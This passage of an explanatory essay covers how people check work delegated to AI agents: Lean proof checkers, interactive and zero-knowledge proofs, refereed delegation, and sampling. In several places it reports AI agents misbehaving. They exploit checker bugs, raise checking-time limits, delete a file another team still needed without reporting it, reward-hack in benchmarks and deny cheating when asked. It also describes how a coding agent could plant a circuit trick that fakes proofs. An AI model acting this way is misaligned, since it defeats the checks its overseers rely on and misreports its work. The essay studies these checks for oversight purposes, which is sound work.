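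A second kernel protects well against accidents, because a proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger unrelated bugs in both kernels. It protects less well against an agent that searches for anything the checkers will accept. Such an agent may intend no harm, but if its only goal is to get a proof accepted, exploiting a kernel bug works as well as writing a valid proof. More capable agents will find more of these bugs. Trail of Bits found the string flaw with the help of GPT-5.6, so the same ability can help developers find and fix bugs first.

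### Checking the statement

Even a perfect checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the file. Buzzard's first test for any AI-written proof is whether that statement matches the author's claim in ordinary language. His post gives a two-line version of Fermat's theorem that looks right but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero. Since 0 + 0 = 0, the statement is false, so no proof of it will pass.

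A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally wrote a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covered only *n* = 4, Lean would accept Fermat's 17th-century proof of that case.

Mismatches between what a paper claims and what its code proves are common. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question from 1960, proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" and assumed that this covered the main result would be wrong about one time in eight. Google DeepMind similarly warns that in *Formal Papers*, its collection of AI-formalised papers, checking whether the formal statements are faithful to the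 originals still requires "human verification".

Fermat's theorem is unusually easy in this respect because its statement takes one line. The classification of finite simple groups is harder. A *group* is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

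Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, formalised the whole proof in 24 days. The formal proof has 43.1 million lines, more than three times as many as the Fermat proof. The work exposed many mistakes in the published articles. These were mostly misprints, errors in tables and missing assumptions, but in 34 places the formal proof had to depart noticeably from the published mathematics. The most serious departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for it and used a different route, as they report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

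Human reviewers had missed these mistakes, some for decades. The classification itself still held, which suggests that mathematicians' sense of which results are right can be more reliable than their written proofs.

To state the theorem in Lean, however, the agents had to define every group on the list. The definitions take about 5,600 lines, and most of the sporadic groups aren't yet in Mathlib. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. If an expert could check 100 lines an hour, the job would take 56 hours. That is far longer than it takes to read Fermat's one line, but far shorter than it would take to read the proof.

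Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. If a definition described the wrong group, a real simple group would probably be missing from the list. The claim that the list is complete would then be false, so Lean would not accept a proof of it. That argument doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad. If the entry for one sporadic group accidentally covered every simple group, the theorem would be true but worthless.

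Software specifications have gaps as well. A general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used file-compression program, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for files of up to a gigabyte. Automated testing later found two bugs in the package. One let an attacker overload the program, which the specification did not rule out. The other was in the C++ code that Lean programs need in order to run, which the proof assumes is correct.

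Much of the heat-pump report contains nothing that can be formally proved. A proof in Lean could confirm that 125 regional figures add up to the national total, but not that the heat pumps were actually bought.

### Proofs that are correct but hard to use

A correct proof may still need maintenance. When Anthropic's project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 and the matching version of Mathlib, 5,672 of its 29,511 proof files (19%) needed individual repair. The old files should still pass under Lean 4.30, but avoiding the repairs that way means relying on a checker that predates the July kernel fix, which Lean 4.33 includes.

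About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess the proof, and Claude described it as unreadable as mathematics. The files have no explanatory comments, and the helper theorems have machine-made names. Roughly 40% of the theorem statements in these files are exact copies of one in another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The agents proved each theorem in isolation, so they often proved the same small fact again. Isolation made the work easy to divide and check, but it made the proof much longer.

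Some proofs also take a lot of computation to check. Lean normally stops checking a proof after a set amount of computation, but about 11,700 files in the Fermat project set their own limits, some of them 2,000 times the default. In Ilin and Nugent's project, the agent also kept raising the limit when proofs took too long to check, at one point to 64 times the default.

One of them eventually told the agent to make everything work within the default limit on checking time. The number of unproved gaps then rose from 3 to 24 before the agent split the long proofs into smaller ones. A delegate can save effort by handing in a proof that is slow to check, which shifts some of the work back to the principal. A fixed limit prevents this.

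Ilin and Nugent mainly wanted to know whether people could build on what the agent produced. They wrote the theorem's statement by hand, using only definitions already in Mathlib, so that the agent couldn't make the theorem trivial by redefining its terms. The agent finished a valid proof of about 5,000 lines in nine working days. One of the authors, an expert in Lean, then spent a week reviewing it as if it were a contribution to Mathlib.

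The agent had created 62 definitions, and the reviewer considered only one well made. Many were needless or far too specific. One was equivalent to a definition already in Mathlib, but its long name referred to three advanced concepts that had nothing to do with it. Another saved only one character of typing. Poor definitions don't harm the proof, but anyone who wants to reuse them has to connect them to the standard ones first, which can be harder than starting again.

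The agents then spent about two weeks responding to the review. They did well on requests with a clear end point, such as renaming files or generalizing a particular theorem. They did poorly when they had to decide for themselves what later users would need, and the definitions didn't noticeably improve. METR's maintainers had a similar complaint about code that passed its tests.

This case involved one theorem, one reviewer and models from the spring of 2026. Newer projects aim for more usable results. In November, Axiom formalised the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents the 16-million-line formalisation as a single library that people and AI agents can use in new proofs, with tags linking each part to the original text.

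Specialists disagree about how fast to formalise mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI's role but worry about calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They think doing it badly would at best waste resources and would more likely cause lasting damage.

Full expert review can't keep up with this output. The Fermat proof has about 10.5 million lines, excluding generated boilerplate. At 5,000 lines a week, one expert would need about 40 years to review it. Ilin and Nugent recommend that experts focus on definitions, theorem statements and overall organisation, and give agents the narrow repairs that a program can confirm are finished.

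## Can a weak checker verify a computation it could not run?

Checking the Fermat proof took a 96-core machine almost six hours because the checker has to go through every step. An *interactive proof* lets a checker skip nearly all of them. A *prover* claims a result for a computation it has carried out, and a *verifier*, which may be far too slow to repeat the work, asks it randomly chosen questions. A prover with the right result can answer them all, but one with a wrong result has to back up each false answer with another, and the last one has to agree with something the verifier can calculate for itself.

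Freivalds' check on matrix products uses a single random question of this kind. Interactive proofs extend the idea to almost any computation, and they need two properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim will very probably convince the verifier. *Soundness* means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability called the *soundness error*. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) require the verifier to accept true claims at least two-thirds of the time and false claims at most one-third of the time. These thresholds are arbitrary, because repeating the conversation with new random questions can bring both kinds of error as close to zero as needed.

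Completeness limits the false-rejection rate, and soundness guarantees a minimum catch rate. An ordinary catch rate is an average over the faults found when it was measured, and it may drop when the delegate changes. Soundness is a much stronger guarantee because it covers every false claim and every prover, including one with unlimited computing power that is trying to cheat. The verifier draws new random numbers for each check, so repeated checks are independent, unlike those of AI reviewers with shared blind spots.

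### Checking a sum without adding it up

Most of these systems rely on the *sum-check protocol*, which dates from around 1990. It lets a prover show what a formula adds up to when each of its variables takes the values 0 and 1 in every combination. Take

*g* = *x*₁*x*₂ + 2*x*₂*x*₃,

with arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. There are eight ways to set the three variables to 0 or 1, and over all eight *g* adds up to 6. With 30 variables there would be more than a billion combinations. The verifier could not add them up, but it could still work out *g* for one particular choice of values.

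An honest prover and a verifier would proceed like this:

1. The prover leaves *x*₁ open, writes *X* for it, and adds up *g* over the other two variables. The result is 2*X* + 2, which it sends to the verifier.
2. The verifier puts in *X* = 0 and *X* = 1 and gets 2 + 4 = 6, which matches the claim. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and fixes *x*₁ at 5. Since 2*X* + 2 is 12 when *X* = 5, the prover now has to show that the rest of the sum is 12.
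3. The prover leaves *x*₂ open and sends 12*X*. The verifier checks that 0 + 12 = 12 and picks 10 for *x*₂. The new target is 120, which is 19 modulo 101.
4. The prover leaves *x*₃ open and sends 20*X* + 50. The verifier checks that 50 + 70 = 120, which is again 19, and picks 7 for *x*₃. The target is now 190, or 89.
5. No variables are left, so the verifier works out *g*(5, 10, 7) itself. It gets 190, or 89, and accepts.

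Now suppose the prover claims the sum is 7. It can't send 2*X* + 2, because 2 + 4 isn't 7. It has to send a different polynomial that passes the check, such as 3*X* + 2, and that commits it to another false claim in the next round.

| Variable left open | True message | False message | Random number | True value | Claimed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 2*X* + 2 | 3*X* + 2 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
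| *x*₂ | 12*X* | 17*X* | 10 | 19 | 69 |
| *x*₃ | 20*X* + 50 | 70*X* + 50 | 7 | 89 | 35 |

Each false message adds up to the value the prover claimed in the previous round, so all three pass. But the verifier then calculates that *g*(5, 10, 7) is 89, not 35, and rejects the claim.

A lying prover can still escape detection by luck. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so in each round at most one of the 101 possible random numbers gives the false message the same value as the true one. In this example that number is always 0. If the verifier had picked it, the prover could have answered truthfully from then on, and the verifier would have accepted the false claim. Over three rounds the chance of this is at most 3/101, or about 3%.

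In general, MIT gives the soundness error as at most *mk*/*p*, where *m* is the number of variables, *k* is the highest power of any one variable, and *p* is the number of values the verifier can choose from. With 30 variables, no powers above 1, and the prime *p* = 2⁶¹ − 1 instead of 101, the error is less than 1 in 10¹⁶. The verifier makes 30 short checks and evaluates *g* once.

The prime must also be large because 6 and 107 are the same number modulo 101, so a prover who claimed that the sum was 107 would pass every check.

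### From a sum to a whole computation

Interactive proofs can verify claims that have no known short evidence, such as the claim that a delivery route is the shortest possible. Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, has an interactive proof. Finding the shortest route is one of these problems. But the prover may have to do an exponential amount of work, which makes the method useless for ordinary delegation.

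Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum made the prover's work manageable in *Delegating Computation* (2017), the full version of a 2008 paper. One of their examples is SETI@home, a project in which volunteers' computers searched radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. A volunteer could report finding nothing in a recording without searching it, and the project lacked the resources to repeat every search.

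The method treats a computation as a *circuit*, a network of gates arranged in layers. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer before. The circuit's *size*, *S*, is the number of gates, and its *depth*, *D*, is the number of layers.

Circuit depth is unrelated to delegation depth. Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions. A circuit that adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, has 20 layers, while a circuit of the same size that keeps a running total has 999,999. In both cases, a person who gives the job to one agent has a delegation depth of one.

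The prover and verifier work backwards from the output:

1. The prover states the output.
2. For each layer, there is a polynomial that takes the same values as the layer's gates and also has values at many other points. If one gate's value is wrong, the polynomial is wrong at almost every point, so a single random point is likely to reveal the error.
3. The polynomial's value at any point is a weighted sum that depends on the gates one layer closer to the input. The prover and verifier run the sum-check protocol on that sum. This leaves the verifier with a claim about two points of the next polynomial, and a short extra exchange reduces them to one.
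4. They repeat this for every layer until the claim concerns the input itself. The verifier has the input, so it can do the last calculation alone.

If the input has length *n*, the verifier's running time is

*n* × (a polynomial in *D* and log *S*).

Size therefore matters very little, because making a circuit a thousand times larger without adding layers raises log₂ *S* by only 10. Depth matters much more, so the method suits computations with many parts that can run in parallel. If each step needs the result of the one before, the circuit has about as many layers as gates, and the verifier saves no work.

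The verifier doesn't have time to read the circuit, so it needs a short description of how the gates connect, which requires the circuit to be regular. For an irregular circuit, Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier study the circuit in advance and keep notes. This preparation takes time that grows with the size of the circuit, and the verifier can safely use the notes for only one proof.

### Replacing the questions with a hash

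Checking by conversation works poorly in a delegation chain. Suppose agent A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and B questions C until B is satisfied. The record of their conversation gives A no assurance, because B and C could have agreed on the questions beforehand. A would have to question C directly, which is central checking again.

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to do without the conversation. The prover computes each "random" number by applying a *hash function*, a procedure that scrambles any data into a random-looking number, to all the messages so far. The prover can't learn the number before settling on the message, and anyone can recompute the hash later. The result is a file that B can pass on to A.

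However, a cheating prover can now test false messages in private. In the example modulo 101, it could try one after another until the hash gave it a number that let the false claim pass, which would take about 34 attempts on average. Practical systems have to make such numbers far rarer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving what a language model computed, with a soundness error of about one in 10³¹. The guarantee also holds only against cheaters with limited computing power.

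The usual security argument assumes that the hash is a perfectly random function, though no real program is one. Goldwasser and colleagues already noted that earlier research had made it highly questionable whether any real function could replace the random one. But the known failures all involved protocols designed to fail.

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov broke a widely used non-interactive form of the layer-by-layer proof. In *How to Prove False Statements*, they showed that for any choice of hash function they could construct a circuit and a proof of a false output that the verifier would accept. Because their circuit computes the hash function, it can calculate the verifier's questions in advance and prepare values that fit them. They also showed how to turn any circuit into another that gives the same outputs, but for which a cheater can "prove" any output.

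This is less of a problem if the principal chooses the program. But coding agents write their own programs, and an agent that also proved what its program did could build this trick into it. Testing would not expose the trick, because the program gives the right outputs whenever someone runs it. The trick works only if the circuit has enough layers to compute the hash, so one defence is to choose a hash that needs more layers than the circuit has.

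### Two providers and a referee

A second provider can make proofs unnecessary. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011), a client has two or more servers run the same program and accepts the output if they all agree. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and a referee, who may be the client, can find out which without repeating the computation.

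Suppose the program takes a billion steps. The referee asks both servers for a hash of the program's memory after 500 million steps. If the hashes match, the servers first diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Each further question halves the remaining stretch. A program with *T* steps needs about log₂ *T* questions, which is 30 here. The referee is left with a single step where the servers agree on the memory before it but not after it. It runs that step itself and sees which server is wrong. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin that does this for Windows programs.

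The client gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, whereas a majority vote would need more than half of them to be honest. If both servers return the same wrong output, there is no dispute to settle, so the client accepts it. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) points out that if they return different wrong outputs, the referee exposes one server and accepts the other's answer. Both servers are more likely to be wrong together if they run the same faulty software. The client also has to give the second server a reason to do the work instead of copying the first.

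*Verde* adapts the scheme to training and running neural networks, where even two honest servers can disagree. Computers round off most of the numbers in a neural network, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes all chips use the same order, but it slows a Llama model with a billion parameters by about 60%. Two servers running it use about 3.2 times the compute time of one ordinary run.

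In a dispute over training, the referee first finds the training step where the servers diverged, then the single operation within it, such as one matrix multiplication. Redoing that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. The servers can save their state at 20 points rather than after every step, then rerun only the disputed stretch, saving at another 20 points within it, and so on. This repeats less than 6% of the training.

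The same search works in a delegation tree if the specification fixes every intermediate result. Suppose two separate teams of agents add up heat-pump sales from the same database for all 125 regional markets and return different national totals. The person compares the five subtotals one level down and finds a pair that differs, then does the same at the next two levels. After at most 15 comparisons, the person has one regional figure to check, whereas verifying every piece would take 155 checks.

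But the guarantee holds only if one of the teams gets everything right. If each section has a 10% chance of being wrong, a team gets all 125 right about twice in a million attempts. Refereed delegation is therefore much better suited to running programs, where faults are rare, than to work that relies on an agent's judgement. Debate between AI systems applies a similar search to arguments, but the referee can't settle the last step of an argument by running it.

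### One proof for the whole chain

If every agent in a tree attached a separate proof to its work, somebody would still have to check them all. Paul Valiant found a way around this in 2008 with *incrementally verifiable computation*, in which each proof also covers the one before it. Suppose each agent in a chain applies a program *F* to what it receives. An agent that receives a result *z* with a proof *π* calculates *F*(*z*) and then proves a statement with two parts:

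- the new result is *F*(*z*);
- the verifier accepts *π* as a proof for *z*.

The statement can include the second part because the verifier is a program, and a proof can cover a run of any program. The last proof therefore covers the entire chain. If running the verifier is a computation of size *V*, each agent has to prove a computation of size *F* + *V*, and the person at the top runs the verifier only once, however many agents there are.

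In 2010 Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer extended this to trees and other networks of parties that don't trust one another, and called it *proof-carrying data*. In the heat-pump tree, each agent that assembles figures would prove that it had added them correctly and that each figure had arrived with a valid proof. The agents would still produce 155 proofs, but the person would check only the five that reached the top, or one if the agents merged them. Unlike with link-by-link checking, the person doesn't have to trust the agents in between, because an agent that skips its checks can't produce a valid proof.

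The closest measurement is in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), where a laptop took 7.6 milliseconds to check the proof of one training step and 132 milliseconds to check a combined proof of a chain of 10,000 steps. Checking the 10,000 proofs separately would have taken 76 seconds. The combined check therefore took about 17 times as long as a single check, but covered 10,000 times as many steps. Producing the proofs took much longer. At 16.8 seconds per step, 10,000 steps would take almost two days.

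The verifier has to be small enough for the next agent to prove that it ran. Checking one of Sable's proofs for a 4,096-token text originally took 17.8 million hash operations, and Solberg reduced this to 4.2 million. Proving each such operation takes about 2.8 microseconds, so proving all 4.2 million would add at least 12 seconds to a proof that takes 92.5 seconds. Solberg has built only parts of this extra layer so far.

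### Why long chains are hard to prove secure

The final proof is useful only if it guarantees that valid earlier proofs exist. To show this, cryptographers use an *extractor*, a procedure that examines a prover and recovers the data it must have used, which here includes the previous proof. They start with the last agent and recover the proof before it, then treat that extraction as a prover and extract again, repeating this back to the start of the chain.

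An extraction can take much longer than the prover it examines. Suppose it takes the square of the prover's running time. If the last agent takes 1,000 steps, the first extraction takes a million, the next 10¹², and the one after that 10²⁴. The argument is meant to show that anyone who forges a proof could also solve a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible, so it fails once the extraction itself is infeasible. Standard security proofs therefore cover only a fixed number of levels. This gap in the argument doesn't give anyone a way to forge a long chain.

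Nir Bitansky, Ran Canetti, Chiesa and Tromer showed in 2013 that a few levels of proofs can cover a long computation if each proof combines many others. With a thousand proofs combined at a time, three levels cover a billion steps.

More recent work removes the limit in some cases. In 2022 Omer Paneth and Rafael Pass constructed incrementally verifiable computation for any polynomial number of steps, with security that depends only on a standard assumption about a hard mathematical problem. Their result applies to deterministic programs, whose output follows entirely from the input. This includes a language model run with fixed random choices.

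In 2024 Chiesa, Ziyi Guan, Shahar Samocha and Eylon Yogev studied proof systems in which the extractor can read the previous proof from the prover's record of hash calculations. Because the extractor doesn't have to run the prover again, the extraction times no longer multiply, and adding levels barely reduces security.

That analysis also treats the hash as perfectly random, even though each agent has to prove a statement about the hash's actual code. The 2025 attack was on a different protocol, but it exploited the same difference between ideal and real hash functions. A program that checks a proof has to compute that proof's hash, so the defence of using a hash too complex for the circuit isn't available here unless successive proofs use different hashes.

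### What the prover pays

In early 2025, Arun and colleagues wrote that proving a computation took at least 10,000 times as much computation as running it. Later that year, *DiFR* described such proofs as impractical for language models. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Repeating this for each of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

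That comparison now looks out of date. A model writes a reply one token at a time, but once the reply is complete, a prover can process all its tokens together. Sable proves the computation of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds using one graphics processor (GPU). According to Solberg, proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and the 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents.

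The table combines figures from *DiFR*, from Solberg, and from Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

| System | Model | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler by Chen and colleagues (2025) | LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 s |
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 0.39 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | 0.34–0.47 s |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.023 s |
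| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.019 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.009 s |

These systems ran on different hardware and offer different levels of security, so small differences between their figures mean little. The Attestable figure comes from a company's blog post. Anthropic's FlashProve looks fastest partly because its figure counts every token in the text it processes, although each proof checks only the next token by default.

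Proofs still take a lot of computation because they use exact arithmetic. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips are built for rough calculations with 8- or 16-bit numbers, whereas proofs need exact numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For a 16,384-token text, Sable handles about 600 billion of these values, too many to fit in memory at once, so it works through the model layer by layer. Before it sees any questions, the prover has to *commit* to these values and to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), usually by publishing a hash of them, so that it can't change them later. In one fine-tuning system that Xia and colleagues measured, proving facts about the fixed weights took about the same amount of work for 64 tokens as for 2,048, so the work per token fell as texts got longer.

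Requiring exact values also reduces accuracy somewhat. Ordinary models round off their numbers, so Sable replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version's first choice for the next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time. On two newer Qwen3 models, the whole-number versions score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues instead let the verifier accept values that are only approximately equal. The larger the error in a prover's claim relative to the allowed difference, the more likely the verifier is to catch it.

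A principal who can run the model should usually do that instead of relying on a proof. At Solberg's prices, running Sable's model again costs about 0.15 cents, and the proof costs 6.4 cents. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, which costs about 0.03 cents at five cents an hour. Running the model takes only about two seconds, but it requires a GPU and the weights, which checking the proof does not. The proof saves money only if roughly 50 to 60 different people would otherwise each run the model again.

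Proofs make more sense when the model's owner keeps the weights secret, so nobody else can run the model. Sable isn't suitable for this because each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would leak them. FlashProve's proofs are *zero-knowledge*, meaning they reveal nothing about the weights.

Refereed delegation costs about 3.2 times as much as one run, which is still less than a tenth of what Sable costs. For the heat-pump report, paying for proofs would cancel out the saving from delegation. The agent's fee for a country section was worth 5 minutes of the person's time. If that fee paid only for computing, a proof costing 41 to 50 times as much would be worth 205 to 250 minutes, more than the 180 minutes it takes to write the section by hand.

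Some schemes are much faster because they give up complete coverage or near-certainty. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks only a path of neurons through the network. The prover commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and the verifier needs 12 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds about 1% to the time a 13-billion-parameter model takes to run. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers, so it would miss a fault in any other layer. It has been tested in one run with a 70-billion-parameter model.

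### The right program and the wrong answer

All these methods establish that a stated program, given stated inputs, produces a stated output. For a language model, they establish that certain weights, a certain prompt and certain random choices lead to a certain text. If the model invents a sales figure for Poland, the proof of that run is still valid. In the heat-pump example, the 20 wrong figures among the agents' 100 would still be wrong if every figure came with a proof.

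The proof removes a different risk, that the provider ran a cheaper model or altered the text. This is useful to a principal who has measured how often a particular model makes mistakes, because that rate applies only if that model did the work.

Even this depends on what the proof covers. Solberg points out that if a provider cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts it as complete. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices a model makes between likely words. Sable covers both, but only for its whole-number version of the model. The trusted base also includes the software. FlashProve's protocol has a proof in Lean, but its developers have only tested the programs that carry it out.

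The proof also doesn't establish that the inputs are reliable. When an agent researching heat pumps reads a web page, the page's text becomes an input to the computation. The proof covers what the model did with that text, but it can't show whether the page was genuine or up to date, or whether the agent should have read a different one.

These proofs are more useful if the principal writes a program that checks the work. Suppose a set of software tests takes ten hours to run. The delegate could run the tests and attach a proof that the code passed, which the principal could check in far less time. The delegate would need extra computation, beyond the ten-hour run, to produce the proof. The proof would show only that the code passed the tests, and METR found that tests often pass code that maintainers would reject.

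For some work, nobody can write such a program. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of designing a compelling logo, where success is a matter of preference. They expect a person to give feedback over several rounds. A proof could confirm which model drew each version, but the client would still have to look at the versions and choose.

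## How much checking can sampling replace?

When no program can check the work and a person has to, they can still save time by checking only a sample. Checking all 125 regional sections of the heat-pump report would take 42 hours, but a random 20 would take less than seven.

If a share *p* of the sections is faulty, a random sample of *n* includes at least one faulty section with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

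A sample of 20 sections has an 88% chance of including at least one faulty section if 10% of all sections are faulty, but only an 18% chance if 1% are.

A clean sample of *n* items also shows, with 95% confidence, that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, fewer than one such sample in 20 would come back clean.

| Clean items | Limit on the fault rate | Checking time at 20 minutes each |
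|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 20 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 hours |

The size of the pool hardly matters. Sixty clean sections in a sample support a 5% limit on the share of faulty sections, whether the report has a few thousand sections or a million. A small pool needs a slightly smaller sample. If six of the 125 sections are faulty, a sample of 49 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. As with link-by-link checking, the person's load therefore stops growing with the tree, but the person no longer has to trust the agents in between.

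However, a sample only measures the fault rate, and any faults in the unchecked sections stay in the report. If exactly one of the 125 sections is wrong, a checker has to read 119 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. A single job also has too few items to show by sampling that it meets the earlier limit, a 5% chance of any undetected error. For a tree of 155 pieces, that limit requires an escape rate of about 0.03%, and showing this by sampling takes roughly 9,050 clean items. That is 58 times the number of pieces in the tree, and the multiple is about the same for a tree of any size. Only a long record of earlier jobs, by the same agents on the same kind of work, could supply that many.

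### Using the sample to decide

Sampling removes more faults if the result determines whether the rest of the work gets checked. Suppose a person receives 1,000 pieces of work, checks 60 at random, and accepts the rest if all 60 are right. If any of the 60 is wrong, the person checks everything and corrects the faults.

| Fault rate on arrival | Chance of a clean sample | Average number of pieces checked | Share still faulty afterwards |
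|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 115 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 55% | 486 | 0.51% |
| 5% | 5% | 957 | 0.22% |
| 20% | almost zero | 1,000 | almost zero |

On average, the share still faulty never exceeds 0.6%, whatever the agents' fault rate. But sampling saves a lot of checking only when faults are already rare. At the 20% fault rate in the earlier example of sales figures, the person checks everything.

### How often agents cheat

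Recent measurements show how rare one kind of fault, *reward hacking*, is. Reward hacking means satisfying whatever scores the work without doing the job as intended. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams of programmers share. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

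| Model | Cheating rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |

At these rates, someone who reads 20 runs will almost certainly see Grok 4.7 cheat, but has an 85% chance of seeing no cheating by GPT-6.2 Astra. The more reliable an agent is, the more runs someone has to read to confirm that it is reliable.

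The rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also had a cheating rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the sample it needs could be from 37 to 249 runs. The rates also come from Gray Swan's tests, and real work may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes the general point that a safety claim can't be sounder than the test behind it. An average can also hide where the cheating happens. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 4%, which would mislead anyone whose work resembled that scenario.

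These sample sizes are sufficient only if whoever reads a run notices any cheating in it. If the reader catches only three cases in four, the required sample rises from 373 runs to 498. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, and reading the models' written reasoning didn't expose every case, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). NIST, the US standards agency, used an AI tool to search old test transcripts for cheating and had people confirm each case, but it warns that the tool may have missed some.

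*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This measures only how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but it doesn't depend on a reader's judgement.

### Samples of samples

Suppose the heat-pump report grows to cover 3,125 local markets, with a fan-out of 5 and a depth of 5. Four levels of agents separate the person from the agents that write the sections. Each of these intermediate agents receives five sections, inspects one and passes only that one up. Every level inspects 20% of what it receives, but the person receives only five of the 3,125 sections, or 0.16%.

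If one section in ten is faulty, a random sample of five will include a faulty one only 41% of the time. Sampling is even less reliable if each agent sends up its best section instead of a random one, because the person could then see five excellent sections while more than 300 faulty ones go unseen.

Drawing 60 sections directly from all 3,125 avoids both problems. It takes 20 hours, and any fault the person finds is one that the agents in between missed, so the sample also measures how well those agents check. But the person needs a complete list of the sections and access to their text and sources. If agents keep only summaries of what their delegates sent, the person can't check the sections this way.

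Scattering the sample is also better than reading whole branches, because faults spread between agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Suppose five of the 125 regional sections are faulty and all five come from the same team. If the person reads every section by two of the 25 teams, the chance of finding the problem is 8%. Reading ten sections drawn at random from the whole report takes as long and gives a 35% chance. After finding one fault, the person can read the rest of that team's work.

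### How financial auditors do it

Auditors have long had to judge accounts that contain more invoices than anyone could read. American auditors of listed companies follow the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's sampling standard, *AS 2315*. The international standard, ISA 530, takes a similar approach.

The auditor starts by setting a *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error an account can contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. In one of the standard's examples, an account holds $1 million and the tolerable misstatement is $50,000. The auditor uses the errors in a sample to estimate the total error in the account. The account is probably acceptable if the estimate is $10,000, but may not be if the estimate is close to $50,000, because the true error could be larger than the estimate.

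Auditors also sample to find out how often a company breaks its own procedures, such as requiring a manager's approval for each payment. The PCAOB considers 60 items without a violation enough to support a limit of 5% on the violation rate, in line with the 3/*n* rule. Two violations are too many, even though they are only 3.3% of the sample, because a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer 42% of the time if the true rate were 5%.

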